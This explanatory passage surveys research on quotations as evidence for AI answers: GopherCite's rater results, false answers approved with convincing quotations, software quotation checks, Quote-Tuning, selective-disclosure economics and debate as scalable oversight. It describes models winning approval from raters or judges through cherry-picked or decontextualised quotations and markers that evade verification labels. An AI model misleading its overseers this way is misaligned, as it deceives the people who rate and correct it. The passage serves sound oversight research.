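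The margins are 90% confidence intervals, which the team calculated as z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion, n is the number of questions and z is about 1.64. They are wide because the samples are small. The gap between GopherCite's 80.0% and the human 83.5% is four questions out of 115, and a new sample could easily reverse it.

The human answers in the first four rows of the table are the most informative about raters. The answers stay the same and only the evidence changes, yet the approval rate rises from 3.5% with a random sentence to 83.5% with a well-chosen paragraph. Raters were evidently reading the evidence and not simply approving answers they recognized as correct. But these answers all came from the dataset's own annotators, who were answering in good faith from Wikipedia, so the comparison does not show how raters treat false answers presented with apparently relevant evidence.

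There are several reasons to treat the headline figures with caution. The Natural Questions raters came from the same pool whose judgments had trained the reward model, so the 80.0% partly reflects how well the system fitted that pool's preferences. New raters judged the ELI5 answers. The team also chose the number of draws for each set after seeing which worked best on the same questions, which slightly inflates the results. They kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, which favours questions that can be answered with evidence.

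As with WebGPT, most of the improvement came from sampling many answers and choosing among them. Reinforcement learning clearly helped when the model gave only one answer, but on Natural Questions it seemed to do harm when the system could choose among 64. Menick and colleagues suspect that it made the answers too similar. They had also trained on four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, which may explain why the reinforcement learning model did better on ELI5. Even on ELI5, raters found a smaller share of its answers plausible as the number of samples grew.

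Raters also compared GopherCite's answers with human ones. They preferred GopherCite's to the answers and paragraphs from Natural Questions 49.5% of the time, and to the linked Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, counting ties as half. Many of these choices depended on how an answer was put together. One rater found it hard to decide which answer was more credible when both gave much the same information in different words.

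### Declining to answer

The operator can also set a threshold on the reward score, and the system displays "I don't know" whenever the best available answer scores below it. The language model itself always attempts an answer, so the operator can make the system more or less cautious without retraining the model. WebGPT had learned from human examples to dodge questions, which gave its operators no such control.

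When GopherCite attempted only the 70% of questions whose answers had the highest reward scores, raters found about 90% of its Natural Questions answers and about 80% of its ELI5 answers plausible and supported. The reward score was better for detecting bad answers than the model's own probability for the answer.

Declining to answer some questions raises the percentage of satisfactory answers, but it also withholds good ones. When the system attempted all 115 Natural Questions items, 92 answers satisfied the raters. At 70% coverage it attempts about 80 and satisfies them on about 72, so it withholds roughly 20 good answers along with 15 bad ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where there are more bad answers and the system withholds about 23 of them along with about 13 good ones.

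At this setting, GopherCite scores above the human 83.5% on Natural Questions, but the humans answered every question. People would presumably also score higher if they could skip hard questions, and Menick and colleagues left that comparison to later work. The threshold uses the reward model's score to filter out answers that raters would probably reject, so a false answer with a convincing quotation can pass.

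### TruthfulQA: answers that raters accepted and that were false

To find out how often this happens, the researchers had two groups judge the same GopherCite answers to TruthfulQA questions, which can lead people and models to repeat falsehoods. One group saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether it was plausible and supported, as usual. The other saw the answer without the quotation, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true and whether it was informative.

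When shown the evidence, raters marked 59.3% of the answers as plausible and supported. In the other test, 22.4% were truthful, and 22.2% were both truthful and informative. Even if raters approved every truthful answer, at least 36.9% of all answers (59.3 minus 22.4), or more than six in ten of the approved ones, were approved with their quotation but false.

On TruthfulQA, plain Gopher with a suitable prompt was truthful 31.0% of the time and both truthful and informative 21.2% of the time. Learning to quote had therefore not made the answers more truthful. GopherCite scored lower on truthfulness alone partly because TruthfulQA counts evasive replies as truthful, and GopherCite almost never gave one. WebGPT had reached 54% on the combined measure. Its raters had to consider whether sources were reliable, which may have helped, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute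 the gap to this.

Raters marked two false answers as plausible and supported. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it replied "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about a fireman whose job is to burn banned books and the houses they are in.

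The raters made different mistakes in the two cases. The Red Bull quotation shows only what the slogan is, so it does not support the answer, and raters who approved it read it too generously. The description of the novel does support the answer if read as a report about the real world, but it does not say that the story is fiction, and the rater had only the title to indicate this. The 59.3% therefore includes claims that raters wrongly judged to be supported as well as claims that are supported but false.

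According to the instructions, raters should have rejected both answers anyway, since an answer the rater knows to be false does not count as supported. Their written comments suggest they knew these answers were false. Menick and colleagues point out that the training examples contained no such cases, so their quality checks did not reveal the problem. They thought clearer guidance could reduce it.

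Clearer guidance would not remove the incentive behind these answers. Few people write down that an energy drink does not make wings grow, so the true answer is hard to support with a quotation, while the slogan saying that it does is all over the web. Suppose that 12 of 16 sampled answers are sensible but come with a quotation that doesn't quite establish them, and the other four repeat the slogan with a quotation that matches perfectly. If raters have tended to approve close matches, the reward model will rank the slogan first, and the system will display it even though most of the samples were sensible.

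The same process can lead to true answers when someone has written a correction. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the familiar 10% figure. Raters also did not accept every quoted claim. GopherCite took one answer from a humorous page about palm reading that said a short heart line means "you are a heartless pig", and raters marked the answer as neither plausible nor supported.

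TruthfulQA's questions are unusual by design, so its results are weak evidence of how often approved answers to everyday questions are false. When Filan asked Irving how often this happens, Irving thought it was quite infrequent but said that the team had not computed a good estimate. The 80% and 67% therefore measure how often raters who saw the evidence approved an answer, and the proportion of approved answers that are true remains unknown.

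In DeepMind's announcement, Menick and colleagues propose letting the system ask the user clarifying questions. With the Red Bull question, for example, it could first ask whether the user means the real drink or the fictional one in its advertisements.

### What one quotation cannot establish

GopherCite supports each answer with one quotation, which is not enough for a claim that rests on several facts or on an argument connecting them. Irving told Filan that this was a deliberate simplification, because the team wanted to get a single quotation working before moving on to several quotations and to opponents who could reply with their own. He was working towards debate, in which models break an argument down until they reach facts that a person can check. Few facts are known to everybody, and quotations would increase the number that people can check.

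Some true claims have no suitable quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. No page is likely to contain that sentence, and proving it directly would take a list of every president's occupations. Debate could help here, because the claim can stand if an opponent who is trying to refute it fails to find a counterexample. Debate would not work for their other example, that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", because no single article can prove or disprove a claim about a percentage.

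On contentious questions, a quotation from one side can make a disputed opinion look like a settled fact. An opponent could at least point out the dispute, but Menick and colleagues expect that a full solution will also need research into the problem's social side. They note that common ways of cleaning up rating data can worsen the problem by reducing a range of opinions to a majority vote. Their own evaluation used majority votes from raters selected partly for agreeing with the researchers.

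The sources can also be wrong or come from someone with an interest in the answer. GopherCite accepted whatever pages Google returned. In one answer from a random sample, it said that wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from the "pristine, cold waters of the Pacific off the coast of Alaska", quoting a company's description of its own fish. Raters marked the answer as supported, although the passage was only about that seller's salmon. Menick and colleagues rejected the idea of a list of approved sources, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic. The method also doesn't rule out cherry-picking, such as quoting a study without mentioning that others failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues hoped that a second model, searching for quotations against the claim, would expose such cases.

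### Sparrow: evidence in conversation

DeepMind applied the method to dialogue in September 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google when evidence seemed useful. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes two aids for its raters. They judged separately whether the chatbot had followed each of a set of written rules, and they saw evidence next to its factual statements. On factual questions, raters found its answers plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

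Sparrow's figure is close to GopherCite's 80% on Natural Questions, but the questions were different, so comparing the two doesn't show whether conversation made the task easier or harder. Both figures measure how often human evaluators approved of the answers, not how often the answers were true. According to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, DeepMind regarded Sparrow as a proof of concept, not ready for release.

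## What software can guarantee about a quotation

GopherCite's raters could take for granted that the quoted words really appeared on the page. Software can provide this guarantee by comparing a finished quotation with the source, by preventing the model from writing anything that the source does not contain, or by having the model name a location and copying out the text itself. All of these methods establish where the words came from, but none establishes that they keep their meaning outside the source. Two invented sentences are enough to show the problem:

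> The drug did not reduce deaths in men. The drug reduced deaths in women.

### Matching a finished quotation

The simplest check runs after the model has finished writing. The software searches the source for the same string of characters as the quotation. An exact check fails if a single character differs, such as a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one, so designers often simplify both texts first. The software in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) removes punctuation and converts everything to lowercase before comparing. A more tolerant check would also accept a near match, such as one with a single word missing or different. The table applies all three checks to the text about the drug.

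| Quotation | Exact match | Ignoring case and punctuation | Also allowing one wrong word | Faithful to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reduce deaths in men" | passes | passes | passes | no |
| "In men, the drug reduced deaths" | fails | passes | passes | no |
| "The drug did reduce deaths in men" | fails | fails | passes | no |
| "The drug did not reduce deaths among men" | fails | fails | passes | yes |
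| "The drug reduced deaths in women" | passes | passes | passes | yes |

The first quotation passes every check, but it starts just after the word "not" and so suggests the opposite of what the source states. The second passes because removing the punctuation joins the two sentences, so the simplified source contains "in men the drug reduced deaths". The third leaves out one word in eight. A check that tolerates this much error would be useful for a badly scanned page, but it can't distinguish a scanning error from a missing "not".

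Showing readers the source text at the matching location, instead of the model's version, would fix the second and third cases, because readers would see the full stop after "men" in one and the "not" in the other. It would not fix the first case, where the two texts are identical.

### Allowing only words from the source

GopherCite prevented mismatches while the model was writing. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Menick and colleagues had the software first rule out any tokens that were forbidden in the part of the response that the model was writing.

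1. In the answer, the model could write anything.
2. In the title, it had to reproduce the title of one of the documents in front of it.
3. In the quotation, it could begin with any token from those documents. It then had to continue an unbroken passage, close the quotation or begin a new one.
4. After the quotation, it could again write anything.

In the drug example, treating each word as one token, "The drug" occurs twice in the source. The next word is "did" in one place and "reduced" in the other, so these are the only two words that can continue the quotation. Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% to "reduces", 20% to "did", 20% to "reduced" and 10% to the marker that closes the quotation. The source does not contain "reduces", so the software removes it and rescales the other probabilities (leaving aside the option of beginning a new quotation):

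P′(w) = P(w) / (sum of P over all allowed continuations).

This gives 40% for "did", 40% for "reduced" and 20% for closing the quotation. Only "not" can follow "The drug did", and only "women" can follow "The drug reduced deaths in".

The constraint therefore stops the model from dropping "not" in the middle of a quotation, but it doesn't control where the quotation begins. If the model begins with "reduce", it can continue with "deaths", "in" and "men" and then close the quotation, which produces the same misleading fragment that passed the exact-match check.

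Forcing a model to copy its quotations from the source also hides a warning sign. After its first round of training on examples, GopherCite's model produced verbatim quotations about 75% of the time without this constraint. Checking the quotations against the source afterwards would have exposed the other quarter, and a developer could have discarded those answers or examined them more closely. With the constraint, a model that would have invented a quotation has to copy text from the source instead, and the result looks like any other quotation.

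The guarantee also depends on the code working correctly. During reinforcement learning, Menick and colleagues penalized quotations that did not match the source, along with wrong titles and empty or very short quotations. They needed the penalty even with constrained sampling because their implementation was an unfinished prototype. Checking each finished quotation against the source takes little compute and would catch such failures.

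### Pointers instead of copied text

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a system in which the model identifies the passages to cite and the software supplies their text, so the model doesn't have to reproduce them.

1. The developer sends one or more documents with the question and turns citations on.
2. The software divides the text into sentences. A developer who wants larger or smaller units can supply ready-made blocks instead.
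3. The model writes its answer, with citations in a standard internal format.
4. The software converts each citation into the cited text and its location.

The location is a range of characters in a plain text document, pages in a PDF, or blocks in a document that the developer has divided. The system would split the drug text into two sentences, at characters 0 to 39 and 39 to 72, counting from zero and excluding the end position. The model could cite either sentence or both, but it could not cite "reduce deaths in men" without the "not". If a developer supplied shorter blocks, such as single phrases, the model could again leave out the "not".

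Having software copy quotations also removes one reason to keep them short. Providers usually charge for each token a model writes, but Anthropic does not count the cited text as output. A full paragraph therefore costs no more to display than a fragment, although it takes the rater longer to read.

In a separate guide to the feature, Anthropic states that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations outside the sources provided. The company also reports that in its own tests the feature had higher recall and precision (roughly, it missed fewer citations and gave fewer wrong ones) than asking for citations in the prompt. Only the first statement is a guarantee, and a citation that meets it can still point to the wrong sentence. The model could also claim that "the drug reduces deaths" and cite the whole second sentence, which supports the claim only for women.

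The feature also does not guarantee that a response will include citations. The documentation advises developers who ask Claude to extract particular facts from a document to check that each fact has both a value and a citation, because the system guarantees neither. If the prompt asks only for structured data, the response may contain few citations or none.

Pointers also make it easy to reverse GopherCite's order, in which the answer comes before the evidence. A system can select passages first and then write each sentence from them. The model can still distort a passage when rewriting it, or select only passages that favour one answer.

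### References to table data and the time they save

When the source is a table, a pointer can identify a single value. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included writing basketball reports from match statistics. The model wrote the name of a field in place of its value, and a program filled in the value. In one report, the program replaced the name of the field for the visiting team's city with "Portland". Readers could hover over a number in the finished report to see which statistic it came from.

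If the model instead writes normally and software then searches the table for each value in the text, the search often fails because the same number can appear in many fields. A 30 in a basketball report could be one player's points or another's minutes, and a search finds both. To compare the methods, three of the researchers checked the references in reports generated from 20 sets of match statistics. They made 9,068 annotations and agreed on 97.8% of them.

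| Correct references | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model names the field while writing | 99.77% | 99.52% |
| Software searches for the value afterwards | 35.40% | 46.10% |

When a quoted phrase occurs more than once in the source, a text search can find every occurrence but cannot determine which one the model relied on.

The program guarantees the values it fills in but not the words around them. If a table lists 50 deaths without a drug and 30 with it, a model could insert both numbers correctly and still write that the drug increased deaths. The models could also write whole phrases without references, and the program could not check those phrases. When a model named a field that did not exist, the program printed "undefined". This error, which readers can see, affected at most 4% of the texts in any test condition. The method somewhat reduced the quality of the basketball reports,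 which generally resembled human-written ones a little less than the models' ordinary reports did. On short biographies of fictional people, texts with references scored about as well as ordinary ones or better, once the models had seen two examples.

In a human study, the references reduced the average time needed to check a text by 20%, and participants also found checking easier. This is direct evidence that a more precise pointer saves work, but the task was favourable. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues designed the method for data that readers already trust, so a checker only has to compare the text with the table. A rater checking a quotation from the web may also have to judge the source and look for missing context, and a link to the exact words does little to speed up either. Faster checking also helps little if people check less carefully and miss more errors.

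### Verified and unverified labels

Software can also display a quotation that does not match its source, as long as it labels the mismatch. Khan and colleagues did this in debates about short stories, in which two language models argued for different answers and a judge who could not see the story chose between them. The debaters put their quotations between special markers, and the software labelled each one verified if it matched the story and unverified if it did not. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations.

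The software did not check or label quotations without the markers. A debater could therefore avoid the "unverified" label by using ordinary quotation marks, and a judge would have to notice that a label was missing.

The word limit could also lead the software to verify a misleading quotation. When the software shortened an argument and the cut fell inside a quotation, it closed the quotation at that point and checked what remained. If it cut "The drug reduced deaths in women" after the fourth word, it would remove the qualification "in women", but the remaining "The drug reduced deaths" would still match the source and receive the "verified" label.

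Labels also have no effect if judges ignore them. Khan and colleagues tested a language model judge on 150 questions by altering the debate transcripts, for example by changing one debater's quotations from verified to unverified. With the first set of instructions, the judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. After that, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotations were unverified and low when the correct debater's were, because the judge discounted unverified quotations even when they supported the right answer. Even so, the researchers list belief in unverified quotations among the remaining biases of such judges.

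Human judges may give the labels a lot of weight. In a survey of the people who judged these debates, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. The label "verified" is risky because it could suggest to judges that someone has checked the claim. A label such as "found in the source" would describe more accurately what the software did.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a similar checker but asked debaters for "passages" instead of "quotes". When asked for quotes, models often copied characters' dialogue, and they extracted nothing from articles without characters. The researchers also question whether such a tool is realistic for supervising AI systems more capable than people. They expect those systems to differ from their supervisors in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents,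 and matching strings cannot show whether an argument is sound.

### Training a model to quote from memory

The systems described so far quote from documents that the model has in front of it. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, instead trained models to reproduce text from Wikipedia that they had memorized during their original training. No human rated the answers. Software scored each one by the share of its 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia:

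score(x) = (25-character strings in x that occur in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character strings in x).

The strings overlap, with a new one starting at each character. To check them quickly, the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can show whether a string belongs to a large collection but not where it occurs. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to each training question.
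2. The software scores each answer.
3. For each question, the software picks two answers of similar length, one with a clearly higher score than the other. It drops the question if no such pair exists.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one. The method, direct preference optimization, learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

Requiring similar lengths stops the model from learning to produce answers of a particular length along with learning to quote. Without this requirement, the trained model's answers became shorter. The table gives percentage scores for versions of Llama 2, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model.

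| Task | Before training | Highest-scoring of 32 answers | After Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| ELI5 | 26.8 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
| Continuing a Wikipedia passage | 25.7 | 47.9 | 59.2 |

A single answer from the trained model contained more quoted text than the best of 32 answers from the original model. The ELI5 result is notable because the model had trained only on Natural Questions. Telling the original model to use information from Wikipedia raised its score on Natural Questions only slightly, to 36.2. Automatic measures of answer quality stayed about the same, and scores on four general tests fell by less than two points.

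Zhang and colleagues illustrate the change by asking who has won the Most Valuable Player award most often in the NBA, the American basketball league. The original model named LeBron James, with "4 championships", and placed Bill Russell behind him with five awards. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and used Wikipedia's wording about his record six awards. The score rose from 3.9 to 60.6.

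However, the score measures copying, and a false sentence can contain copied words. If the drug text were in the collection, "The drug reduced deaths in men" would score 50%, because three of its six 25-character strings occur in the sentence about women. The fragment "reduce deaths in men" would not count, because it has only 20 characters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats many short quotations and a few long ones alike, although long ones are preferable.

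"Verifiable by Design" argues that more quoting leaves readers with less text to check. This holds if readers trust Wikipedia and each quotation is long enough to contain a complete claim. But a reader who wants to see the surrounding text needs to know which article the quotation came from, and the Bloom filter used to check quotations does not store that.

Some evidence suggests that training on this score also made answers more accurate. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, according to automatic judges. A rise in truthfulness alone would have been a weaker result, because the trained model also declined to answer slightly more often, and declining can count as truthful. GopherCite had shown no such clear gain over plain Gopher. This may be because GopherCite quoted whatever pages Google returned, whereas Quote-Tuning rewards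 only text from Wikipedia, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

### When a faithful quotation does not match

Strict matching also rejects quotations that no reader would object to, often because they contain an ellipsis. Menick and colleagues gave Gopher example quotations with omissions marked by dots in square brackets, including "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". This joins the beginning of one sentence to the end of a later one, which is fair because the later sentence begins with "This statement", meaning the balance sheet. Software can check that each piece occurs in the source and that the pieces are in the right order, but "The drug did [...] reduce deaths in men" would pass the same test even if the omitted word were "not". A safer rule is to allow omissions only between complete sentences and to let the reader expand the omitted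 text.

Differences in spelling and layout cause other failures. A PDF may split a word across two lines, and two copies of the same article may come from different dates. When Zhang and colleagues scored a passage taken from Wikipedia itself, it reached only 94.1%, which they attribute to text processing and possible differences between versions. Software can reasonably ignore line breaks and variant apostrophes, but discarding all punctuation lets through errors like the one in the table of quotations about the drug. Some documents have no text to match. Anthropic's feature, for example, cannot cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text.

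Software can't match a translated quotation to a source in another language. It can verify the original wording and display it beside the translation, but the model wrote the translation, so a rater who doesn't know the original language needs another way to check it. The same applies to the model's paraphrases. If the source itself only paraphrases a study, a perfect match shows what the source says about the study, but not whether the study supports it.

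Web pages also change, so a match holds only for the copy the software read. A rater who opens the page a month later may find the sentence gone and wrongly conclude that the model invented it. If the publisher has corrected the sentence, the quotation was genuine but the source no longer supports the claim. Saving a dated copy of the page preserves the evidence for the match, and checking the live page as well would reveal later changes.

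### Restoring the surrounding text

Quoting whole sentences is the easiest way to prevent the error in "reduce deaths in men". The system can extend any match to the nearest sentence boundaries, or allow the model to point only to complete sentences. This keeps the "not" but doesn't help when the qualification is in the next sentence. Suppose the source read "The drug reduced deaths. This was true only in women." Quoting only the first sentence would mislead the reader, even though the quotation would be complete and verbatim.

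Showing the neighbouring sentences would solve that case, but it would also give the rater more to read. Adding two sentences on each side turns a one-sentence quotation into five sentences. No fixed number is always enough, because a paper may describe its result on the first page and its limitations on the last.

Highlighting the quotation in the full page avoids having to decide in advance how much surrounding text to show. The rater can read the highlighted sentence first and continue in either direction if something seems to be missing. Character positions make this simple for plain text. For PDFs, Anthropic's feature gives only page numbers, so an interface would have to search the page for the cited text. The rater still has to decide to read on, and the highlight draws attention to the passage the model chose.

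If developers use the ratings for training, they also have to give the surrounding text to the reward model. GopherCite's reward model did not receive this text, so it could not account for missing context.

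## How a genuine quotation can mislead: models of selective evidence

Restoring the text around a quotation helps only when the missing information is on the same page, and it is often somewhere else. Suppose a language model generates the false claim that an old road bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. The quotations below are invented, but each could occur word for word in a real source and pass any software check.

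| Problem | Quotation | What the rater doesn't see | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted counter-evidence | "We found no cracks in the deck." | Two other inspections found cracks in the piers | Other sources |
| Lost qualifier | "The bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries." | The next sentence: "This assumes that the council completes the repairs." | The rest of the page |
| Wrong genre | "Forty-tonne lorries crossed the old bridge all night." | The page is a chapter of a novel | The page, and sometimes its title or the tone of the quotation |
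| Unreliable source | "It'll take 40 tonnes, no problem." | The writer is an anonymous commenter who gives no grounds | The page shows who wrote it, but only other sources show whether it is right |
| Outdated source | "The weight limit is 40 tonnes." | The council later lowered the limit to 18 tonnes | An old date on the page is a warning, and a newer source settles the matter |
| Tangential passage | "Lorries make up a third of the bridge's traffic." | Nothing that matters | The quotation itself |

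A rater who reads only the quotation can reliably catch only one problem, that the passage is tangential to the claim. Even then the rater must read carefully, since GopherCite's raters accepted Red Bull's slogan as evidence that the drink gives people wings.

A quotation that loses a qualifier is decontextualized, meaning that its sense changes when a reader restores the surrounding text. A rater can catch the error in the table by reading on. But if a newspaper dropped the qualifier when it reported an engineer's findings, the rater would have to find the engineer's own report. The categories also overlap. For example, GopherCite quoted a company's description of its own salmon, which was both advertising and an unreliable source.

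Omitting counter-evidence, or cherry-picking, is the hardest problem to detect because everything on the quoted page can be true. The deck may really have had no cracks, and the inspector may have been competent and honest. To catch the omission, a rater has to discover that other inspections exist.

### The arithmetic of selection

How much a favourable passage should count depends on how the model found it. Suppose a passage picked at random favours a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false claim with probability 0.2, and that passages are independent given whether the claim is true. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One random favourable passage has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a rater who started at even odds should now think the claim 80%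 likely to be true.

Now suppose that the model searches ten passages and shows one that favours the claim. It can do this whenever at least one of the ten is favourable:

- if the claim is true, with probability 1 − 0.2^10, or almost exactly 1;
- if the claim is false, with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.893.

The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.893, or about 1.12, so the rater should move only from 50% to 53%. The passage on the screen may be the same in both cases. The next table shows how quickly the passage's evidential value falls as the search grows.

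| Passages searched, one favourable shown | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.67 | 73% |
| 5 | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 53% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 50% |

Raters rarely know which row they are in. WebGPT's raters, for example, saw only the passages that the model had chosen to quote.

Requiring more passages restores much of the lost value. Let X be the number of favourable passages among the ten, and let p be the probability that any one of them is favourable. If the model must show five favourable passages, it can do so with probability

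P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) p^k (1 − p)^(10 − k), summed from k = 5 to k = 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from ten. With p = 0.8 this gives 0.9936, and with p = 0.2 it gives 0.0328. The ratio is about 30, which takes a rater from even odds to 97%. Five favourable passages picked at random would have had a ratio of 4^5, or 1,024, so selection still removes a good deal. The requirement also has to keep pace with the search. Among 100 passages, a false claim has 20 favourable ones on average, so nearly every false claim could meet a demand for five.

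The ratio of 30 depends on independence, because a false claim gets five favourable passages only if at least five sources are separately wrong. If all ten pages copy one original report, they are either all favourable or all unfavourable. The model can then show five favourable passages with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the ratio falls back to 4. If there are two original reports, each copied on five pages, one favourable report is enough to supply all five quotations, and the ratio drops to 0.96 / 0.36, or 2.67. The five quotations look far more convincing than a single passage picked at random, but they are weaker evidence.

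### What a reader should conclude from silence

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and decides which true facts to disclose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. The buyer knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller can be as vague as he likes but cannot lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and might as well disclose the exact number. Economists call this unravelling.

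Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but not falsify them. Let θ be the product's quality, x the full data and r(x) the salesman's report. He always has the option of revealing everything, so he will make a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality:

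E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], for every x.

A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so both sides of this inequality have the same average, E[θ]. If one side were ever strictly larger, the averages would differ. The two sides must therefore be equal, so the salesman conceals nothing relevant to the buyer's decision.

The result needs strong assumptions. Grossman considers only statements that take almost no effort to communicate and that the buyer can verify afterwards at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need years of medical training to understand. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to say but impossible to verify. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests relaxing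 this assumption by making N random and impossible to verify, but does not pursue the idea.

A change to the apple example shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose that half of all sellers never counted their apples, and that buyers cannot tell which sellers did. Let s be the number of apples that buyers expect in an unlabelled box. Sellers who counted fewer than s stay silent and mix with those who never counted. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and fractions are allowed for simplicity, then

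s = (50 + (s/100)(s/2)) / (1 + s/100),

which gives s ≈ 41. A seller who knows that his box holds ten apples now says nothing and gets the price of 41. Raters are in a similar position when a language model attaches no counter-evidence, since they cannot tell whether it found none or left some out.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who knows N but can process only k pieces of data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that everything withheld is no better than the worst item shown. This assumption can turn apparent support for a claim into evidence against it. Suppose, with the probabilities used above, that a language model has to show its best five passages out of ten, and it shows four that favour the claim and one that does not. If the five had been chosen at random, the likelihood ratio would have been 4^(4 − 1), or 64, in favour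 of the claim. But the model would have shown a fifth favourable passage if it had one, so the five it left out must all be unfavourable. Four of the ten passages therefore favour the claim and six oppose it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4^(4 − 6), or 1/16, so the evidence is against the claim.

### When the reader can check only one thing

Selection can even help a reader who allows for it. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein analyse a speaker who wants a listener to grant a request regardless of its merit. The request's merit depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one.

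Suppose that each fact is a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that the request deserves approval if the two scores add up to at least 1. A listener who checks one score at random and approves if it is at least 0.5 makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. If the speaker picks the score, it will be the higher of the two. The same threshold again gives 25% errors, but now every error is an undeserved approval. With a threshold t of at least 0.5, the error rate is

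(1 − t)² + (2t − 1)² / 2,

where the first term covers undeserved approvals and the second undeserved refusals. The minimum is at t = 2/3, where the listener errs only a sixth of the time. The speaker's choice has become useful, because it directs the single check to the most informative place, but only for a listener who sets a higher standard than random evidence would need. A rater who treats a chosen quotation like a random one loses this advantage.

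Full disclosure doesn't solve the problem if the interested party decides where to look. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt but must report the full results of the investigation. The judge wants the just outcome, and both start out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. An incriminating result then occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty. That is just enough to convict, because the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that only 30% are guilty.

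A language model can do much the same by choosing its search terms. A list of every page it opened would reveal passages it read and left out, but not the pages a fairer search would have found.

### When a second party has the opposite interest

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts asked when rival informants help a decision-maker. If the decision-maker knows what kinds of evidence exist and what an informant wants, a rival may be unnecessary, because the decision-maker's suspicion alone can force the informant to disclose everything. A less knowledgeable decision-maker may benefit from a rival, but a rival is not always enough. For example, two manufacturers may both prefer to stay silent about a danger that their products share.

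Competition works best when the parties' interests are so opposed that, for each important fact, one of them gains by revealing it. Both parties must also know the facts and be able to prove them. The decision-maker can then be less suspicious and know less beforehand. This matters for raters, who seldom know what evidence exists.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) apply a related idea to training AI systems. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is rewarded only for winning. The argument depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a claim to test in each setting.

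Their notation shows what an opponent changes. Let q be the question whether a claim is true, x the quotation offered in its favour, and H the judge's verdict, which is 1 for acceptance. With one system, the claim succeeds if

∃x. H(q, x) = 1,

that is, if a convincing quotation exists. With an opponent, it succeeds if

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some quotation remains convincing after every possible reply y. The sentence stating that the bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries passes the first test. It fails the second once the opponent quotes the next sentence, about the unfinished repairs.

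Irving and colleagues prove that longer exchanges of this kind could settle any problem in PSPACE with perfect play. PSPACE is a very large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge in the proof is an algorithm that can check only simple steps. The researchers call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to achieve it.

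### What an opponent can and cannot settle

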